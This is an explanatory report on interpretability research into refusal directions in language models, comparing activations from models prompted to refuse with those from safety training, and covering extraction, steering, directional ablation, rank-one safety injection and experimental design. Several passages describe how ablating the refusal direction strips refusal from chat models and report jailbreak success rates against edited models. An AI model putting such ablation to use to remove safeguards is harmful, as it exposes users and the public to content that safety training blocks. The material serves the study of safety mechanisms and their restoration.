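# Whether refusal activations obtained by prompting match those produced by safety training

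## What refusal activations are and why researchers prompt for them

A language model refuses when it declines to carry out a request. Developers train chat assistants to refuse harmful requests. To learn how refusal works, researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns a prompt into a reply, and look for what differs when it refuses. This method requires a model that refuses, and some models rarely do.

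Suppose a researcher has a model without safety training that answers almost every request, including one for a phishing email. She adds an instruction before the request telling the model to refuse whatever the user asks, and the model now replies with an apology. She saves the activations. They may match what safety training would have produced in the same model, or they may only reflect a model following an unusual instruction.

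The wording of a model's refusals does not show whether prompting and safety training produce the same activations. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) gives two refusals by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. In one, a user asks for text that viciously bullies a child, and the model apologises and suggests talking to a trusted adult. In the other, a user asks for a comparison of nuclear fission and fusion, but the prompt also tells the model to refuse all requests, and it replies that it cannot assist. The two replies read much alike. Evidence on the underlying activations is mixed. Models seem to have much of what refusal relies on before any safety training, which supports using prompted refusals as a shortcut. But in the safety-trained models that Wang and colleagues tested, the internal directions that control refusal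 of harmful requests had little control over refusal on instruction.

### Activations, layers and training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers: 32 of them in Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and 80 in its 70-billion-parameter sibling. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called the MLP then transforms what has collected at each position. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

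$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ entering layer $l$. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, adds a token to the text, and repeats.

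Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so a researcher can inspect and alter the computation there. Much of the work on refusal also relies on the hypothesis that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, if a text has some property, its activations lie further along a certain direction than they otherwise would. Researchers have reported such directions for truth, sentiment and the language of a text, among others.

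Developers first pre-train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given a question, a base model may continue with a second question. Fine-tuning on dialogues then turns it into a chat model that follows instructions. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, using either examples of refusals to imitate or preferences between better and worse replies. In this report, trained refusal means refusal that results from safety training. The prompt need not mention refusal for it to occur. Prompted refusal means refusal that a researcher induces through the prompt, with an instruction, a role description or the opening words of a reply.

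### Finding a refusal direction

The usual method for extracting refusal from activations comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They run the model on 128 harmful instructions from public test collections, such as a request for a virus that destroys data, and 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday tasks, such as naming two benefits of going to college. They record activations at the marker tokens that the chat format places after the user's message. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply, so whatever determines the reply should be present in those activations.

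For each layer $l$ and each marker position $i$ they then take the difference in means, which is the average activation on the harmful set minus the average on the harmless set:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Averaging activations across prompts cancels out the details specific to each one. Requests for a virus and for a way into a locked building share little except that both are harmful and a safety-trained model will refuse both. The vector $r$ is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones.

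In Llama-3 8B Instruct, five marker positions and 32 layers give 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues compare them on 32 more harmful prompts and 32 more harmless ones, using a quick proxy for refusal: the probability the model assigns to the tokens that usually begin its refusals (for Llama 3, the "I" of "I cannot"). They keep a candidate only if adding it makes the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts and removing it barely changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They also discard candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might only block the word "I". From the rest, they pick the vector whose removal most reduces refusal of harmful prompts. For this model, that vector came from layer 12, at the marker that closes the user's turn.

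The researchers then use two interventions to test whether this vector helps cause refusal. In the first, a form of steering, they add the vector to the activations at its own layer, at all token positions, while the model processes a harmless request.

$$x' = x + r$$

The second is directional ablation. With $\hat{r}$ for the vector scaled to length one, the product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ measures how far an activation extends along the direction, and the researchers subtract exactly that part at every layer and every position:

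$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

The model's activations then have no component along $\hat{r}$ at any point. Wang and colleagues describe adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient to cause a behaviour, and ablating it as evidence on whether it is necessary. Ablation is more informative about mechanism, because if removing a direction stops the model's ordinary refusals, those refusals depended on it. Adding a large enough multiple of the direction might cause refusal through a mechanism that ordinary refusals never use.

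Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablation sharply reduced refusal of 100 harmful instructions, and addition caused refusal of harmless ones. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, ablation reduced the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier rated safe from 97% to 15%. They concluded that a single direction mediates refusal in each model.

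What the direction represents is less certain. When the researchers added it to Gemma 7B, a Google model, and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. If the direction represented only refusal, there would be little reason for the reply to mention danger. Arditi and colleagues caution that the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the vector may represent something like "harm" or "danger".

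The method has changed little since then. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies the same formula to 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, while Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) use 32 of each in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions generally raised refusal rates, but the size of the increase varied widely between model families and was largest in Llama models.

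### Models that do not refuse

Non-refusing models include base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse, and some chat models that received only light safety training. Arditi and colleagues, for example, generated harmful replies for a fine-tuning experiment with Mistral 7B Instruct, which they describe as competent and low in refusals. Other models have had refusal removed on purpose. In *COSMIC*, a study of how to select refusal directions, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used two such models, Dolphin and Lexi-Uncensored, both versions of Llama 3.1 8B that hobbyists had fine-tuned for "uncensored" compliance. They made three more by ablating the refusal direction from ordinary chat models.

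The first problem in applying the 2024 recipe to such models is choosing a vector. Arditi and colleagues drop harmful validation prompts that the model is unlikely to refuse, which here would be nearly all of them. They also rank candidate vectors by how much refusal each one removes, and these models have almost none to remove. Siu and colleagues point out more generally that existing selection methods assume the model already refuses harmful prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses a variant of the recipe that subtracts the average activation over prompts the model did not refuse from the average over prompts it did. If a model refuses nothing, there are no refused prompts to average over.

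A subtler difficulty concerns what the difference in means would contain even if the selection step worked. A crude model makes it visible. Suppose that harmful content shifts the average activation by a vector $h$, and that an upcoming refusal shifts it by a vector $f$. Let $p_1$ be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses and $p_0$ the share of harmless ones. Then

$$r \approx h + (p_1 - p_0)\,f$$

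In a safety-trained model, $p_1$ is close to one and $p_0$ is close to zero, so $r$ contains both shifts. In a non-refusing model, both shares are near zero, so only $h$ is left. The researcher would then have a harmfulness direction, which separates requests the model represents as harmful from harmless ones, and might mistake it for a refusal direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues from experiments on three chat models that the two can differ.

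Fine-tuning results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that $h$ survives when a model stops refusing. They fine-tuned chat models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and the models began to accept harmful requests that had not been in the training set. But activations at the end of the user's message stayed about as close to the average for harmful requests as before. The refusal representation also changed little, so some of $f$ may remain in a model that no longer refuses, and the standard contrast might still pick it up.

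Siu and colleagues replaced the selection step with one that compares activations and ignores the model's output, then looked for directions in their five weakly aligned models. Adding these directions cut compliance with harmful requests by 10 to 20%, with little extra refusal of harmless ones. Contrasting harmful and harmless requests can therefore find directions that affect compliance in such models, but the effect was modest and erratic. In the ablated Gemma model, steering two or three times as hard raised compliance with harmful requests above its level without steering.

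To test the same formula in the opposite case, they gave safety-trained models a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) ordering them to refuse every request, so both sides of the contrast consisted of refusals. With $p_1$ and $p_0$ both near one, $f$ should again cancel, and in Qwen2.5-72B it seems to have done so. They then removed the system prompt and tested the extracted directions. Ablating a direction from the all-refusing prompts left the model complying with 17% of harmful requests, against 89% when the direction came from ordinary prompts and only the selection prompts included the order. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the direction from the all-refusing prompts worked better, at 84% against 63%. Perhaps $h$ alone is enough to control refusal in that model, or perhaps refusing on instruction and refusing harmful requests do not combine as simply as the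 formula assumes.

Researchers can get around the missing refusals by prompting, keeping the request fixed and changing only whether the model refuses it. Wang and colleagues do this with harmless questions. They instruct a model to write both a refusal and a helpful answer to the same question, then compare the activations on the two texts. They note that this method applies more widely than contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, because it doesn't need naturally distinct sets of prompts. It also requires no training, and $h$ drops out because the request is the same in both cases.

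Something else comes in, though. In the terms of the crude model, the prompted contrast gives

$$r_{\text{prompted}} \approx f' + g$$

where $f'$ is the shift that goes with refusing on instruction and $g$ is everything else that differs between the two sides, such as the text of the instruction or the words of the reply. A careful design can shrink $g$. No design can guarantee that $f'$ is the same as $f$.

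### Four things "reproduce" can mean

Whether $f'$ matches $f$ depends partly on the kind of safety training, so any claim that prompting reproduces trained refusal has to specify the training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares models whose refusal examples opened in 8 different ways with models whose examples opened in 16. Ablating a refusal direction lowered the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points in the first group and up to about 38 in the second. More varied training examples apparently left the models less dependent on a single direction. Also, not all developers still train for outright refusal. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, but gave GPT-5 Thinking "safe-completion" training, which focuses on whether the output is safe.

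Any comparison of prompted and trained refusal must also specify what should match. The weakest claim is that a prompted model declines in words like those a safety-trained model would use. Researchers can check this with a list of stock phrases or a classifier, and most instructable models will probably pass. But similar wording is weak evidence that the activations match. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-3 8B Instruct and asked it to say "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb", it wrote the sentence. A model can evidently produce refusal words without the direction that trained refusal depends on.

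A claim about similar vectors concerns the activations themselves. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Intermediate values are hard to interpret. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma-2-9B-IT, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, and found typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, with some pairs close to zero. Two random vectors with thousands of entries would score near zero, so 0.5 indicates a good deal in common. It also leaves most of each vector unshared: at a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

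Vectors that are similar in this sense can still have different effects, so a claim that they have the same causal effect needs separate tests. When Joad and colleagues added their 11 directions during generation, all of them had almost the same effect. Each increased refusals of harmful prompts and, along with them, mistaken refusals of benign ones. Ablation revealed a difference, because removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. From the addition test alone, the researchers would have concluded that the directions were interchangeable. Directions can also differ in the content of the replies they produce, as well as in how often they cause refusals. In one matched pair of prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*,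 adding a direction taken from refusals for lack of knowledge produced more replies about not knowing, and adding one taken from safety refusals produced more replies about safety.

The strongest claim is that the model produces both sets of activations from the same features of the input by the same internal steps. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads (units that move information between token positions) that contribute most to the refusal direction on harmful prompts. Those heads normally draw on the part of the prompt that contains the harmful request. If a prompt orders the model to refuse a harmless question about nuclear fusion, it has no harmful content for them to draw on, so the activations must come from some other part of the input, even if the resulting vector is identical.

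Safety training has its own effects on that upstream stage. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes safety-training an uncensored Llama 3 and then testing it on harmless fragments of the harmful training requests, such as a request for steps to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet "legally and securely". The refusal rate fell as the researchers reworded these fragments to be less like the training requests. The model had learned to refuse in response to cues specific to its training data, some of them harmless. An instruction to refuse everything neither provides such cues nor depends on them. The researcher with the compliant model might obtain a vector that matches trained refusal in direction and causal effect, and still be unable to tell from it which requests a safety-trained version of her model would refuse.

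## How to collect refusal activations from a model that does not refuse

A researcher can get a compliant model to refuse by instructing it to, by giving it a role in which refusing is likely, or by writing the first words of the refusal herself. She can also take a vector from a related model that does refuse. Each method involves subtracting one set of activations from another, so the result includes whatever differs between the sets, and the differences other than refusal depend on the method.

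### Instructing the model to refuse

The usual way to make such a model refuse is with a system prompt, which can be unconditional or conditional. Wang and colleagues' unconditional prompt describes an assistant that "must refuse all requests" and must say clearly that it cannot assist. Their conditional prompt reads, in part, "For the harmful queries, you must politely but firmly decline", so the model has to work out for itself which requests are harmful, as a safety-trained model does. They use both prompts to test directions rather than extract them, but the same wording would also work for extraction.

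To extract a vector, the researcher runs the same requests with and without the instruction and records activations at the end of the prompt, before the reply starts. Because the requests are identical, the harmfulness shift $h$ cancels. But attention can carry information from the instruction to every later token, so the activations may also reflect a longer prompt, a commanding tone and a described role. She can cancel much of this by giving the other prompts an instruction of similar length, in the same place, to answer every request in full.

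Small choices of wording leave traces too. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, contrasted replies to the same harmful requests under two system prompts. One asked for a single-sentence refusal with no reasons. The other asked for a single-sentence refusal followed by an explanation and a safe alternative. Both sets of replies were refusals, yet the difference in means between them still gave a usable vector $v$. They removed the part of it that lay along their refusal vector $r$,

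$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot r}{r \cdot r}\, r$$

and added the remainder during generation, together with $r$. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the replies became more constructive. An instruction about the form of a refusal can evidently leave its own direction in the activations, and a researcher who specifies the form will collect that direction along with the refusal.

Dictating the exact words is riskier still. In their all-refusing prompts, Siu and colleagues told the model to respond with "I can't fulfill that request" whatever the user wrote. A model about to copy a set sentence may be in much the same state whatever the sentence is. Arditi and colleagues found that a model could still write a refusal sentence on command after they removed its refusal direction. It seems better to tell the model to decline and let it choose the words.

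### Two answers to the same harmless question

A second method uses instructions to produce text, then removes the instructions before recording activations. Wang and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B write 200 harmless questions, using a template that asked for many types, from factual to creative, and forbade any mention of the behaviour under study. For each question they prompted for five refusals and five helpful answers. They kept 200 pairs that a second model judged to contain a real refusal and a real answer. They then joined each question to its reply, ran the model under study on the joined text, and recorded the activation at the last token.

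The instruction never appears in the recorded text, so it can't contaminate the contrast directly, but the replies can. A refusal usually takes a sentence or two, while a helpful answer may run to several paragraphs about the subject, so the last tokens of the two replies differ in position and in what precedes them. The method also works with text written by any model, so the activations may show how a model represents a refusal it has read, which could differ from how it represents a request it is about to decline.

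The timing of the recording is another problem. The standard contrast between harmful and harmless requests uses activations from the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues follow this for refusal of harmful requests, but they record refusal on instruction at the last token of the reply, when the refusal is already over. Some of the difference they report between the two kinds of refusal could therefore come from when they recorded the activations.

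### Supplying the first words of a refusal

If a model will not refuse even when told to, a researcher can write the beginning of the refusal for it. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) combined each of 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca with 100 typical refusal openings and 100 compliant ones, giving 10,000 contrasting pairs. For example, "Sorry I can't" follows "Explain dark matter" in one text, and "Sure! Let me" follows it in the other. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the opening's tokens.

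They subtracted the overall average from all the activations and used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, instead of taking a simple difference in means. The first component captures the difference between refusing and complying if that difference is the largest source of variation. PCA needs care, though. Wang and colleagues apply it to the differences between paired activations after subtracting the average difference, which is the vector that the standard method computes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report effective control of harmful-request refusals with two other ways of summarising the differences, but not with PCA.

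With stock openings, the model never has to refuse, so no attempt can fail. Each question appears on both sides of the comparison, so its content cancels, and averaging over 100 different openings removes most of the effect of their particular wording. But averaging doesn't remove what refusal openings have in common, such as apology, negation and talk of being an AI model. The model is also processing words it didn't generate, so its activations may only reflect that an apology is under way.

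This contamination is hard to detect because trained refusal may encode some of the same wording. In a case study of OLMo-2 1B Instruct, a small open model, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* traces the refusal direction to the activation changes from learning the first token of refusals. The prompted and trained vectors could therefore agree because both encode "Sorry" or "I can't". A researcher who finds agreement should repeat the comparison with refusals that open with different words.

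Adding the resulting vector makes a model refuse all kinds of requests, including harmless ones. Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B, for example, declined to name two countries that use the euro. This makes sense because the contrast used to extract the vector did not involve harmful requests. Lee and colleagues therefore built a separate "condition vector" from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and applied the refusal vector only when the prompt's activations met the condition. In Hermes 2 Pro, a version of Llama 3 tuned on example dialogues, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, and refusals of harmless ones from 1.0% to 2.4%. So the model could already recognise harmful prompts and produce refusals but mostly lacked a link between the two, and stock openings supply activations only for producing refusals.

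### A role for a base model

Base models follow instructions unreliably, but they continue documents, so a researcher can make refusal likely by writing a transcript in which an assistant is about to respond to a harmful request. In one informal test, reported in an online discussion, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the transcript had only plain labels for the user and the assistant. Adding the system prompt of Vicuna, an early chat model, before the transcript made it refuse all of them.

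The Vicuna prompt describes a chat between a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. It does not mention refusal. The assistant role alone was apparently enough to make the model refuse, perhaps because text about AI assistants in the training data often shows them declining requests.

In many of the refusals, however, the model claimed that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. The model was also weak in general and often produced nonsense. The report gives no figure for refusals of harmless requests under the same role, so it is impossible to tell how far the refusals depended on harm. Activations from such a run would mix the effects of the role, the transcript format and whatever accompanies claiming inability.

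*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* offers a way to separate inability from unwillingness. It uses prompts in groups of four. Two share a template, such as a request for someone's phone number, but the model lacks the knowledge to answer one, while the other involves a real and sensitive target. Each has a matched control that the model can properly answer. Subtracting each control's activations from its partner's gives one direction for refusals due to ignorance and another for refusals on safety grounds. Before treating role-induced refusals as similar to trained ones, a researcher could compare them with both directions.

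### Borrowing a direction from an aligned sibling

The last method takes a vector from a related, safety-trained model instead of the compliant one. In *InferAligner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned versions of LLaMA2-7B for finance, medicine and mathematics, without safety training. They took the vector from LLaMA2-Chat, which Meta built on the same base model and trained for safety. The vector was the difference between the mean activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts, measured at the last token of each prompt and scaled to length one.

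They also computed the same contrast in each compliant model, but used it only to detect harmful prompts. They added the borrowed vector, at layers 12 to 23 and every token position, only when a prompt's activation fell on the harmful side of a threshold. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply dropped from 32–38% to zero in all three models, and accuracy on the financial, medical and mathematical tests did not change.

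They tried to steer with the compliant model's own vector, but adding it did not effectively reduce harmful replies. Subtracting it did, though the replies became unclear and sometimes irrelevant. The crude model roughly predicts this, since a vector that is mostly $h$ can detect harm without being able to cause refusal.

A borrowed vector also captures differences unrelated to refusal. In *InferAligner*, the harmful prompts are instructions from AdvBench, a collection of harmful behaviours, while the harmless ones are questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The contrast therefore includes the difference between instructions and questions. The method also requires a safety-trained model built on the same base. Where none exists, *InferAligner* suggests sending a canned refusal whenever the detector fires, which protects users but yields no activations. Because the vector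 comes from safety training, it can't show what prompting produces, but it can serve as a comparison for someone studying prompted refusal.

### A full case: rank-one safety injection

If a compliant model's own contrast fails, a system prompt might repair it. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, tried this on four uncensored Dolphin 3.0 models. Their method, rank-one safety injection, builds a refusal direction permanently into a model's weights. They extract a direction $\hat{s}$ of length one from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then change every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

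$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{\top}$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$. For an input $u$, the edited matrix produces its usual output $Wu$ plus $\alpha(\bar{w}^{\top}u)\,\hat{s}$. The factor $\bar{w}^{\top}u$ is the average entry of $Wu$, so the amount added along $\hat{s}$ varies with the input. The edit requires no training.

For safety-trained models, Abu Shairah and colleagues extracted the refusal direction by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions, without a system prompt. They expected this to fail on the Dolphin models, which had little refusal left to extract, so they added a system prompt for those. The prompt describes a responsible assistant, lists kinds of harmful requests from self-harm to unsafe medical advice, forbids workarounds, and twice requires every refusal to begin with "I am sorry" or "I can't".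 They put it before both the harmful and the harmless instructions when extracting the direction, and removed it for testing.

The table gives the percentage of 550 harmful requests that each model refused, according to the classifier Llama Guard 3. The last column comes from a control in which Abu Shairah and colleagues extracted the direction without the system prompt.

| Dolphin 3.0 version | Before the edit | Direction extracted with the prompt | Direction extracted without it |
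|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5 | 46.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0 | 86.0 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 47.8 |

In three of the four models, the edit without the prompt reduced refusals, while the edit with the prompt greatly increased them. Compliance with harmless requests stayed above 99% throughout. This is good evidence that a prompted contrast can yield a direction that causes refusal in a model tuned to comply, even after the prompt is removed.

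The exception is the Llama 3.1 8B version, where the plain contrast already produced most of the effect. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the uncensoring had not completely erased this model's safety signal. The prompt also mattered less in their jailbreak tests, which wrap the harmful request in text designed to defeat refusal. In the Qwen version, one set of attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time before the edit, 44.0% with the prompted direction and 52.7% with the unprompted one. In the Llama 3.1 8B version, the unprompted direction did slightly better than the prompted one, with the same attacks succeeding 81.3% of the time rather than 82.3%.

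It is harder to say what the prompted direction represents. Abu Shairah and colleagues write that the prompt "artificially introduces a refusal subspace that would otherwise be absent", but also that the models "retain a latent safety direction". Their results are consistent with prompting either creating a new direction or uncovering one left by safety training. They had both Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and its Dolphin counterpart available, but they report no comparison between the two models' directions.

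In a smaller experiment, they extracted directions from safety-trained models with the same system prompt, and the results were worse than with the plain contrast. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, refusal of harmful requests reached 86.0%, against 92.7% with the plain contrast and 79.5% with no edit. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, attacks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 16.0% of the time, against 1.8% with the plain contrast and 14.8% with no edit, so the prompted direction gave no protection. They conclude that these models already contain the full safety signal and do not need the prompt. But if the prompt only brought out the same direction, it should have done little harm. It seems more likely that the prompt changed what the contrast contained, though one model per measure is weak evidence.

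### Choosing the token position and the layer

Every method also requires the researcher to choose where to record activations. They can be recorded at the end of the prompt, before the model replies, or at the opening words of the reply, as a refusal begins, or at the end of the reply. The end of the prompt is the natural choice for a comparison with trained refusal, because most studies of trained refusal record there. In a base model, training has not given any chat markers a special role, so the researcher has to use something like the last token of the label that introduces the assistant's reply.

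Arditi and colleagues chose among layers and positions using the tokens that tend to begin refusals. Siu and colleagues point out that such a test easily misclassifies replies. For example, checking whether a reply begins with "I" would flag "I can do that!" as a refusal and miss "Here's why I cannot help". The errors will be worse in a model whose refusals are odd or incompetent.

COSMIC, their alternative, uses activations alone. It starts from the usual candidates and finds the tenth of the layers where the average harmful and average harmless activations are least similar, on the assumption that these layers carry most of what distinguishes refusal. For each candidate $r$, it adds $r$ on harmless prompts and ablates $r$ on harmful ones, and records the activations in those layers at the first token of the reply. The score is

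$$\cos(\bar{a}_{+r},\, \bar{b}) + \cos(\bar{a},\, \bar{b}_{-r})$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the average harmless and harmful activations, $\bar{a}_{+r}$ is the harmless average after addition and $\bar{b}_{-r}$ is the harmful average after ablation. A good candidate makes harmless prompts look harmful to the later layers, and harmful ones look harmless. COSMIC filters out late layers and disruptive vectors much as Arditi and colleagues do, then takes the highest score.

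COSMIC's selection doesn't use the model's output, so it still works when the model is instructed to refuse everything. When Siu and colleagues added that instruction to the selection prompts only, the share of harmful requests that models answered after ablation changed by at most two percentage points. But in a model that doesn't refuse, $\bar{b}$ is an average over harmful requests that the model is about to answer, so COSMIC will select the vector that best imitates harmfulness. With prompted refusals, a researcher could compute $\bar{b}$ from prompts with the instruction and $\bar{a}$ from prompts without it, but a vector would then also score higher for reproducing the effects of the instruction's text. The researcher would still need to check that the chosen vector causes refusal without the instruction.

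The best place to record may also change when the model is instructed to refuse. When every prompt included that instruction, the location COSMIC selected for Llama-3.1-8B moved from the fifth-last token at layer 10 to the last token at layer 11, and for Qwen2.5-72B from the third-last token at layer 49 to the fifth-last at layer 58. A researcher who searches separately for prompted and trained refusal may therefore compare vectors from different places, and a low similarity could reflect that alone. Also comparing them at matched positions and layers is safer.

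### Removing failed refusals

Instructions to refuse often fail, particularly in the models where a researcher most needs them. *InferAligner* reports a test of a prompt that told fine-tuned LLaMA2 models to put harmlessness before helpfulness. With the prompt, the finance model gave harmful replies to 21.3% of harmful requests, down from 38.4%, and the mathematics model to 7.5%, down from 36.8%. If a researcher averages over every instructed prompt regardless of the reply, some of the "refusal" activations will come from compliance, and the difference in means will shrink towards zero.

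A researcher has to generate the model's replies and check whether they are refusals. Searching for a list of refusal phrases is easy but crude. The InferAligner researchers labelled 120 replies by hand as harmful or not. A language model judge matched 98.2% of those labels, while phrase matching and two other methods each matched 78.3% at most. The judge that Wang and colleagues use has a third option besides yes and no, for repetitive or incoherent replies. That option matters for a model like Pythia 12B, which may produce nonsense that is neither a refusal nor an answer.

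Filtering can also introduce bias. If the model ignores the instruction whenever a question is about cooking, and the researcher drops the failed refusals but keeps the matching answers, one side of the contrast loses its cooking questions and the vector slightly reflects the topic. She should drop both members of each pair instead. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* applies a stricter rule, keeping a group of four prompts only if all six models in the study refuse the two that call for refusal and answer the two controls. That left 213 groups from 384 candidate pairs. The remaining groups are clean, but they are also the clearest cases, so vectors from them may reveal little about borderline requests.

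Cases where the model ignores a refusal instruction can also be useful. Kwon and colleagues build their refusal vector entirely from harmful prompts, subtracting the average activation over those the model complied with from the average over those it refused. They do this in safety-trained models without an instruction. The same contrast should work in a compliant model that obeys a refusal instruction only some of the time, because both averages then include the instruction and the harm. However, the refused requests may be more blatantly harmful, in which case the difference would again contain some of $h$.

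### A four-cell design

Most of these contaminants come from changing two things at once, or from changing one and having no record of the other. The remedy is to cross them. The researcher takes a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, as alike as possible in topic and form, and runs each with and without an instruction to refuse everything. In the terms of the crude model, with $b$ for the average activation on an ordinary harmless request, a non-refusing model gives these four averages:

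| | No instruction | Told to refuse everything |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | $b$ | $b + f' + g$ |
| Harmful request | $b + h$ | $b + h + f' + g + k$ |

As before, $h$ is the shift for harmful content, $f'$ is the shift for refusing on instruction, and $g$ is everything else the instruction changes. The new term $k$ is any shift that appears only when a harmful request comes with an instruction to refuse.

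The difference down the first column is $h$, the harmfulness direction. The difference across the top row is $f' + g$, prompted refusal with no harm involved. Using an instruction to answer everything as the baseline, instead of no instruction, would shrink $g$. The difference across the bottom row is $f' + g + k$, so subtracting the top-row difference from it leaves $k$. If $k$ is close to zero, the instruction has the same effect on a phishing email as on a question about dark matter. A large $k$ would mean that the model's handling of the instruction depends on harm, as trained refusal does.

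A conditional instruction changes the table in a useful way. If the researcher tells the model to refuse only harmful requests and it obeys, the harmless instructed cell becomes $b + g$, since the model reads the instruction but still answers. Both cells in that column contain the same instruction, so going down it gives $h + f' + k$. This is the contrast that Abu Shairah and colleagues used on the Dolphin models, and harmfulness is still in it. Subtracting the uninstructed column removes it:

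$$\big[(b + h + f' + g + k) - (b + g)\big] - \big[(b + h) - b\big] = f' + k$$

This subtraction removes the effects of both the harmful content and the instruction's text if the shifts add up as the crude model assumes. Abu Shairah and colleagues had the data for it, because they extracted the direction both with and without the system prompt.

Wang and colleagues' ablation tests come close to the full design. They use harmful requests with no instruction, with the conditional instruction, and with the unconditional one, as well as harmless requests with the unconditional instruction. Their addition tests cover harmless requests with no instruction. They leave out harmless requests with the conditional instruction, where the model has been told to refuse some requests and has to recognise that these are not among them.

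## How to test whether prompted and trained activations match

A researcher needs to compare refusal activations from a prompted model with those from a safety-trained model. The trained model and the measure she chooses both limit what the comparison can show.

### Choosing the trained reference

The cleanest comparison starts from one checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. The researcher records the model's activations while an instruction makes it refuse, then safety-trains a copy and records the copy's activations on harmful requests without the instruction. Both models share an architecture and a pre-training run, so the differences come from the prompt and the safety training.

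Fine-tuning also changes things other than refusal, and two more copies of the model help to account for this. She can fine-tune one on harmless dialogues that contain no refusals, to see how far fine-tuning moves the activations even without refusal training. She can safety-train the other on the same data with a different random seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used a similar design, post-training three base models under four seeds each. In all twelve models, ablating the model's own refusal direction doubled its vulnerability to plain harmful requests. The agreement between two seeds is a realistic ceiling, since a prompted vector is unlikely to match a trained one better than a second run of the same training would.

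Having the model before and after training also allows a useful subtraction. In the crude model used earlier, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests gives roughly $h$, the shift for harmful content, before safety training, and $h + f$ afterwards, where $f$ is the shift for refusing. So

$$r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}} \approx f$$

This method works only if training does not change $h$. A researcher can check this by fitting a classifier for harmful requests on the original checkpoint and testing it on the trained one.

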